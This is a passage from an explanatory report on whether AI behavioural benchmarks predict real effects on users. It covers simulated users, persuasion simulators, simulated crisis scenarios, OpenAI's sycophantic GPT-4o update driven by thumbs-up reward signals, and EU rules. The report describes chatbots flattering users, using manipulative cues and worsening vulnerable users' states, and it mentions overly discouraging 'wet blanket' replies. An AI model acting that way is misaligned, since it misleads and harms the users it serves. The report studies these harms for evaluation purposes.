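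The researchers think the rates differed because simulated participants behaved differently from real people in conversation. Each simulated participant was instructed to act as either an expert or a novice, and to be either resistant or receptive. A resistant user may give the model more opportunities to appeal to guilt or fear. The researchers also note that they could prompt the model more adversarially than would be acceptable in a human study, because no real person was in the conversation. If they used more adversarial prompts here, some of the gap comes from the prompts. They used the simulated participants only to count cues, not to estimate how many people would change their minds.

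### Simulated patients

To test whether simulated users reach the same conclusions as people, Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and the trial's two questions, and let it consult the same three chatbots. They ran ten conversations with each chatbot about each scenario, 300 in all.

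The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right health service 57.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. A hospital relying on the simulation would have expected the chatbots to help patients name conditions better than a search engine does, but people using them did worse than the control group. GPT-4o, which played the patients, probably used its medical knowledge to recognise good suggestions even though it was told it had none.

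The simulated patients' results also varied less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, where the minority who choose wrongly matter most. If one person in five would stay at home with a bleed around the brain, a test in which every simulated patient calls an ambulance would miss the danger.

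A simulation could get the averages wrong and still show which scenarios people find hard. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line to predict people's scores from simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too.

| Chatbot | Slope for choosing a service | Slope for naming a condition |
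|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for choosing a service may make the simulation look worse than it was. Simulated scores were mostly 0% or 100%, while people's scores varied less, so the slope would be below 1 even if the simulation had ranked the scenarios correctly. For naming conditions, simulated scores showed no sign of a relationship with people's scores, although ten scenarios per chatbot are too few to rule out a modest one.

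### Training a simulator on real conversations

Chang and colleagues tried to make a simulator more realistic by fine-tuning it on people's conversations about 237 of the ChatBench questions. The simulator, also based on GPT-4o, learned to imitate people's messages and their final answers, including the wrong ones. It receives a question and writes an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either sends another message or submits an answer. The researchers tested it on questions it had not seen, with ten simulated conversations for each.

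The table shows how well several methods predicted people's accuracy on those new questions, as correlations.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, letter-only answers | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Chatbot alone, free-text answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| An earlier simulator, IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| New simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| New simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

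Before fine-tuning, the simulator made too few of the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well they would do. For GPT-4o, fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.22 and reduced the average error from 19 to 15 percentage points. For Llama, it raised the correlation by 0.26 and reduced the average error from 23 to 17 points.

The gain is smaller over the best simple method, which is to give the chatbot the question and let it answer freely. Without fine-tuning, the simulator predicted people's accuracy less well than this method did. The fine-tuned simulator clearly beat this method for GPT-4o, but its lead for Llama (0.65 against 0.61) could easily be due to chance. The simpler forecast described earlier, which combines the chatbot's score with people's unaided accuracy, did almost as well, although on a different set of questions.

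The simulator learned from users of two chatbots, and Chang and colleagues tested it on new questions with those same chatbots. Benchmarks are most useful for forecasting the effects of a new model, but people might make different mistakes with a model that asks better questions or explains itself more clearly. Checking whether the simulator can predict those mistakes would require repeating the test with a chatbot whose users were not in the training data.

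### Simulated people as targets of persuasion

Voters are harder to simulate than students, because a simulated student can get a question wrong in only a few ways, while a simulated voter has to respond to an argument as a person with opinions would. Several of the persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared score a model by how far it changes another model's stated view, so they depend on the second model responding as a person would.

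*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested the assumption with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, both replies answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight language models played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their mind.

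Since half the replies had worked, tossing a coin would give the wrong answer 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41.1% to 46.1% of the time. For the best of them, GPT-5.5, agreement with people corrected for chance was:

κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. The models had only the posters' writing to go on, and another person might also struggle to guess which reply would convince a stranger. A persuasion benchmark doesn't need to predict each person's response if it predicts the average correctly.

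But the averages were unreliable too. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third. The same arguments would look more than twice as effective in a test that used Gemini as the persuaded person as in one that used GLM. The wording of the task had an even larger effect. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it predicted that the poster would accept only about 20% of the replies.

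People and models also differed in which features of an argument persuaded them, though both found longer replies and replies with links more convincing. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Assertive wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no detectable effect on the models. A developer who trained a chatbot to avoid whatever persuades simulated people could therefore leave it just as persuasive to real ones. A panel of several models would not solve this, because the models agreed with one another much more than with people.

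### Tracing beliefs through a conversation

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a simulator that keeps an explicit record of what the simulated person believes. They first had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked people to rate their belief in the claim from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. The ratings followed two broad patterns. They moved about 4 points on average in 44 conversations and about 44 points in another 40, where a large early shift was followed by a partial return.

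The simulator processes each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and estimates which of the simulated person's beliefs each one affects.
2. A Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities, updates those beliefs. A change in one belief, for instance that short videos reduce attention span, can then change the person's view of social media.
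3. A language model writes the person's reply to fit the updated beliefs.

To test the new simulator, the researchers asked 76 people for their views on one claim and several related beliefs, before and after a conversation. They compared each person's results with those of a simulated person and another real person who both started with similar beliefs. On a scale where 1 is the full range of belief, the average error was 0.143 for the new simulator, about 0.145 for two ordinary language models and 0.151 for another real person.

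Comparing the simulators' errors with the differences between people favours any simulator that stays near the average, so the lower errors of all three don't show that they understood people better than people understand each other. Suppose three people with the same starting beliefs end up at 20, 50 and 80. Using one person's result to predict another's gives an average error of 40 points. A simulator that always ends at 50 has an average error of 20, even though it reproduces none of the variation between people. The gaps between the simulators are also tiny, and Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

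Their other tests separated the simulators more clearly. One persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. It moved the ordinary language models more than GPT-5's arguments did, but moved the Bayesian simulator less. In a ranking of six persuaders that included leading commercial models, the repeating one came first or second when an ordinary language model played the person, and last with the Bayesian simulator. Last place is more plausible, although the researchers did not test the repeating persuader on people. A persuasion score based on simulated people can therefore depend heavily on which simulator is used.

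### Simulated crises

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tests four models with simulated users. GPT-5 generated 2,160 scenarios about addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide from 18 real cases in which chatbots had reportedly contributed to severe harm, including suicides. Across the four models, 37.0% of the classified replies were labelled "worsens". The label describes replies to simulated users, so this figure doesn't measure harm to real people, although it could easily be cited as evidence that models which pass safety tests made vulnerable users worse.

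But the researchers did not measure anyone's outcome. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages in advance, and each model received them in the same order whatever it replied, so a simulated user's decline did not depend on the chatbot's replies. In one scenario, a child called Mia begins by telling the chatbot about her puppy. By the end, her hands are shaking and she threatens to smash her iPad if the chatbot doesn't come back. A chatbot that urged her to talk to her mother would have received the same final message as one that encouraged her to keep their friendship secret.

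GPT-5-mini labelled each reply by whether it made further harm more or less likely. It was given a description of the scenario, including the harm that was supposed to follow, but not the earlier conversation. The label "worsens" covers replies that validate harmful beliefs, enable dangerous behaviour or miss clear warning signs. These are judgements about the chatbot's behaviour, like those in ImpactBench.

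Simulated users are still useful for comparing models. On average across the six subjects, the judge classed 86.7% of GPT-5's replies as improving the situation, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play and companionship. A difference this large is a good reason to prefer GPT-5 for someone in crisis, even without evidence about patients. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose the four models because people use them widely, not because they had passed safety tests, so the results don't show whether passing such a test protects users.

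*SimAI* states that its results describe how models behave towards simulated vulnerable users rather than real patients. It recommends checking these results against conversations in which experts play the user and, where ethical, against conversations from ordinary use.

### How to check a simulator

A flawed simulator can pass a weak check, so Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined the checks themselves in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They planted ten faults in a simulator and tested whether existing methods gave the faulty versions lower scores. The faults included approving broken work, favouring one agent, pursuing a different goal and stopping too early.

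Of four existing sets of checks, two caught six faults, one caught five and one caught none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed agents' scores and ranks. Some scores improved when the simulated users approved broken work.

Zhou and colleagues recommend three checks together:

- **Ranking.** Simulated users should put agents in the same order as real users do.
- **Population.** As a group, simulated users should make requests, report problems and respond to errors in about the same proportions as real users.
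- **Individual conversations.** Each simulated user should keep the goal, requirements and manner of the real person it represents.

The researchers' own set of checks caught all ten faults, which is less impressive than it sounds because they designed both the faults and the checks. The results also show why one check is not enough. Cutting conversations short made the simulated population look more realistic on some measures, because the simulator normally talked for longer than people do.

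They then applied the checks to six simulators, using 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like apps and games. No simulator came first on all three. For ranking, they used Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs of agents two rankings put in the same order. With nine agents there are 36 pairs, and the best simulator agreed with real users on 30:

τ = (30 − 6) / 36 = 0.67

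That simulator came fourth for matching the population. The one that matched the population best agreed with real users on 26 pairs, four fewer. With nine agents, that difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the most realistic simulator must also be the best at choosing products.

The real users' ranking was based on the satisfaction they expressed in their messages, so matching it perfectly would not show that a simulator predicts learning, belief or well-being. To check a simulator for a behavioural benchmark, researchers would have to compare rankings based on those outcomes. If they ran the trial of ten chatbots described earlier, they could see whether simulated students' opinions of their own essays ranked the chatbots in the same order as real students' opinions did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends reserving simulators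 for fast, repeatable comparisons and verifying claims about real users separately with people. The college's check should include chatbots that the simulator's makers did not use to build it, because the college needs forecasts for products that no students have tried yet.

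## What is lost when nobody checks

Suppose the college runs no trial and simply buys the chatbot with the better flattery score. Its chance of getting the one that is better for students depends on ρ, the correlation between score and outcome across chatbots. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is a straight line), the chance is:

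P(right choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance of choosing the better chatbot | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% |

The formula comes from comparing two chatbots picked at random. Choosing the one with the higher score is right when the difference in score and the difference in outcome have the same sign. If we rescale the scatter plot of these differences into a circular cloud, every direction from the centre is equally likely, and the formula gives the share of directions in which the original differences have the same sign.

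The last column gives the average gain from following the score as a share of the gain from always choosing the better chatbot. At ρ = 0.45 the college would choose wrongly about a third of the time but still get 45% of the possible gain, because most of its mistakes would happen when the chatbots had similar effects.

The chance of picking the better product also depends on the gap between the two scores, since products on a real shortlist are not a random pair. If the gap is d standard deviations, the chance is Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At ρ = 0.45, a gap of 0.2 gives 53% and a gap of 2 gives 76%. The formulas fail if a few products are far more harmful than the rest but have ordinary scores. ρ could also be negative, in which case the college would do better choosing at random than by score.

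Nobody knows the correlation, ρ, between chatbots' flattery scores and students' views of their own work. If two chatbots are otherwise equal, the college can use the score to choose between them as long as it believes ρ is positive. But if the less flattering one costs more or explains things less clearly, the college has to know how much difference a lower flattery score makes to students. It can only guess at this unless someone compares the scores with students' views.

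### Scores that did not predict results

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system did well on its usual measure but disappointed in use. It describes three kinds of failure.

*Proxy displacement* means treating something easy to measure as if it were the thing that matters. One widely used type of healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs to decide who needed extra care. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients it rated as equally at risk. Without this bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of automatic enrolments instead of 17.7%. Researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of health, a check that behavioural benchmarks usually lack.

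*Temporal collapse* means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. The mental-health chatbot Woebot reduced symptoms over two to three weeks, but reviews of such chatbots found weak and mixed evidence of benefit at longer follow-up. *Distributional concealment* means that an average hides who loses out. For example, personalised learning systems can raise average test scores while helping weaker students much less than stronger ones.

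The Epic Sepsis Model is the clearest example of a badly chosen product. Many hospitals used it to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own validation, but when outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

These cases show that the problem is real, but they don't show how common it is, because Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for failures. Some entries are only worries, such as the suggestion that AI summaries "plausibly" weaken students' memory. None of the cases involves a buyer who chose the worse of two chatbots because of a behavioural score. Such a mistake would be hard to notice without the missing comparison.

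### Training away the wrong behaviour

A benchmark score that poorly predicts outcomes can do more damage when used to train a model than when used to make a single purchase, because training changes the model in whatever way improves the score. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, validating language mainly made people enjoy a chatbot, while one-sided facts made their views more extreme. A developer who tried to reduce extreme views by training a chatbot to score lower on validation could therefore make it less pleasant but just as polarising.

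No study has followed such a mistake from training to users, but there is evidence that reducing one kind of sycophancy can leave others in place. Ye and colleagues note that OpenAI reported changes to make GPT-5 less sycophantic, yet the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the test based on personal advice. They also cite researchers who found that a model represented sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately, and who could raise or lower each independently. A developer who removes sycophantic praise may therefore leave sycophantic agreement unchanged.

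Training can also remove something useful. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones). The two changes may be unrelated. But if a discouraging reply led a student to abandon a promising essay, a sycophancy score would not measure that loss.

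In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, warmer versions of a chatbot increased attachment but had no detectable average effect on emotional or social health. This gives some support for making a chatbot colder to reduce attachment, but doing so to make ordinary users healthier would take away something people liked without evidence from the trial that their health would improve.

### The GPT-4o update

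OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a harm that no test covered. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company later published a detailed account of how the update passed its review.

OpenAI trains a model by rating its responses with several reward signals and adjusting it to produce more of the highly rated ones. The April 2025 update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

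| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
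| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some thought its behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy tests | – | Not part of the release process |

The expert testers had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, but had not made that work part of the release process. It had to decide whether a few people's unease outweighed good test results and positive signals from users, and it chose to launch.

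The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the launch, OpenAI had evidence from real users on whether they liked the model, but not on whether it was good for them. The accuracy–approval gap is a reason not to treat the first as a measure of the second. A useful validation study would have needed to compare the automated tests with measures of benefit to users. If OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings instead, it might have found a strong correlation and become even more confident in the wrong decision.

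Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It committed to treating problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and users seemed happy. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase for some releases and publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and said this would become a larger part of its safety work.

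These are sensible changes, and a sycophancy test would probably have caught this update, since its behaviour was obvious within days. But the list does not include checking whether sycophancy scores predict effects on users, so OpenAI could still miss a subtler change that harms users or block one that doesn't. The account also includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

Other developers could easily have similar gaps. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 documented which risks they left out, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on familiar risks can create unwarranted confidence. A company whose model passes every test for familiar risks has learned little about other harms.

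### What regulators and developers ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to providers of the most advanced models. The chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This category covers manipulation on a large scale or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would not normally include an ordinary flattering chatbot.

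The Code allows evidence from users but does not require it. Companies must evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", but studies with people are only one of the possible methods listed, along with question sets and benchmarks. Surveys and interviews about effects on vulnerable groups are also optional. After release, companies must monitor their models, but they can choose from methods ranging from collecting user feedback to supporting independent research.

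The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, which it defines as whether a result can stand in for *the model's behaviour* outside the test. A company could satisfy this by showing that its model manipulates as rarely in ordinary use as in the test, without finding out whether the manipulation works. The Code also requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, so somebody has to infer effects from behaviour. A company without a human study can base that estimate partly on expert opinion or simulations.

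Benchmark scores can also reduce outside scrutiny. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved one if three conditions hold:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

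The company can then skip independent external evaluation for that risk. For manipulation, the second condition is weak protection. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that persuasion tests often differ in which models they rank as most persuasive, so a new model could score lower than the old one on the chosen benchmark and still change more people's minds. The other conditions and a required safety margin provide some protection, but a company that has never measured its models' effects on people may not know about a difference that should disqualify it from skipping the evaluation.

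According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the EU's AI Office told companies at a meeting in July 2026 that information about real-world use and behaviour could complement tests done before release. This information could help show whether benchmarks predict effects on users, but only if companies collect it about users as well as models.

Google has done more than the Code requires. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of its four main areas of severe risk, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes its experiments with human participants as the foundation for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran those experiments, explain that the company's original safety documents left out how often the model used manipulative cues. They published those figures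 later. The cue counts were a poor guide to the model's effect on people, so a safety report based only on them would have been much less informative.

Anthropic's cards show how developers use well-being scores. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes user well-being in a standard set of tests of how the model handles requests, and reports mixed results across the set compared with Mythos 5. The earlier card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reported some worse responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. Fixing bad responses to suicidal people before measuring the effects of those responses is clearly right. But the college should not assume it would get the same protection, because a product built on the model may use a different system prompt.

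### The case against requiring validation everywhere

The most practical objection to requiring a user study for every score is that trials are too slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. A four-week trial, with time for recruitment and analysis, could take up most of that period, and an effect on learning might take a whole semester to appear.

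This is a good argument against running a long trial for every update, but developers could instead check on several models whether a benchmark predicts effects on users, then use it to screen new ones. Medical researchers use surrogate endpoints in a similar way. The relationship between scores and effects could weaken as models change, so developers would have to repeat the study periodically and run a trial when a new model behaved very differently from the old ones.

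A £200,000 trial would cost £40 per student for a college with 5,000 students, but 0.04 pence per user for a company with 500 million users. It would make little sense for every college to pay for its own large trial when the developer could run one and publish the result. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that failures in use cost far more than the studies that could prevent them. This is plausible for hospitals, but Mondal and Bhardwaj do not add up the costs on either side, and a study saves nothing if its result would not change anyone's decision.

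Monitoring products after release is essential, but it doesn't replace checking them beforehand because, as Mondal and Bhardwaj point out, it detects harm only after it has begun. It can also miss gradual harm. Monitoring helped OpenAI withdraw its update within days, but the problem with that update was easy to notice. If a chatbot slowly made people lonelier, few would report it, and the company would have trouble separating the chatbot's effect from everything else in their lives.

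More seriously, researchers can't ethically cause the worst harms to study them, for example by randomly assigning suicidal people to a chatbot expected to make them worse. Akbulut and colleagues used imaginary investments and small bonuses for this reason.

Researchers can still measure milder effects that may lead to serious ones, such as a small loss of confidence or a reluctance to ask a friend for help. They could also randomly give some of a chatbot's existing users a version expected to be safer and see whether they do better. Neither approach would show exactly how often a bad reply leads to a death. For harms that severe, developers should act on expert judgement without waiting for better evidence.

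Rare harms also require enormous samples. Suppose a chatbot doubles the monthly rate of some crisis from 1 in 10,000 people to 2 in 10,000. To detect this 80% of the time, researchers would need about:

2.8² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 people per group

A small trial with no crises would offer little reassurance. If none of 1,000 people had a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 1.5 million people among 500 million users.

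Large companies have enough users for such comparisons, and because they often release updates gradually, they could compare people who have the new version with people who don't. Measuring the crises is harder, because a company has conversations rather than medical records. Researchers could manage with fewer participants by recruiting people at higher risk, with their consent and proper support. If 1% of one group and 2% of the other had a crisis, the study would need about 2,300 people per group.

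The last objection is partly correct. Some behaviour is wrong whatever its effect; an attempt to manipulate someone is a process harm even if it fails. A developer can therefore justify training a model not to lie to users without running a trial. It still needs evidence that its test detects lying, and it should not claim that a better score means fewer people hold false beliefs. Effects also matter when goals conflict. If making a chatbot less manipulative also made it refuse more medical questions, the developer would need to know how much each change affected people.

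### Cheaper partial checks

Someone who can't run a full trial can still test parts of the inference from benchmark scores to effects on users. The easiest check is to weight scores by how often people make the relevant kind of request, as Yu and colleagues suggest. In one set of tests, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of violent or extremist prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones, so it looked slightly safer on sexual content. But sexual requests were about 7.5 times as common in a public collection of real chats. Multiplying the failure rates by the frequencies gives about 150 violent and 900 sexual requests let through per 100,000 queries. (Yu and colleagues print different results for these two categories, but those don't follow from their own formula.) The calculation shows which kind of failure is more frequent, but not which does more harm.

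Buyers can also score only the cases that resemble their own. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose choosing test cases to match a particular kind of user and goal, then checking the score against data from real use. If the college wants feedback on philosophy essays, it could start by ignoring the flattery benchmark's chemistry questions. This would remove one obvious source of error, but the score would still need to be checked against real use.

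To assess outcomes, Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend measuring how the AI changes what a person can do. The result depends on the comparison. Comparing a student's work with and without the chatbot on the same day shows whether it helps with the task, while testing the student without it before and after a term can show whether they learned anything. The before-and-after test also needs a similar group who used something else, since most students improve over a term anyway.

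The college could do this during an ordinary pilot. It could randomly assign 400 students to two chatbots, ask them to predict their essay marks and compare the predictions with the marks their teachers give without knowing who used which chatbot. If the errors in students' predictions have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the smallest difference in average overconfidence that the pilot would detect 80% of the time is:

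2.8 × 10 × √(2 / 200) = 2.8 marks

The pilot would probably miss a difference of 1.9 marks, the estimate in the earlier example comparing Claude and DeepSeek. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 430 students per chatbot. Two chatbots are also far too few to validate the flattery score. But the pilot would directly measure the outcome the college cares about, for the two products it might buy, and several colleges could pool their results.
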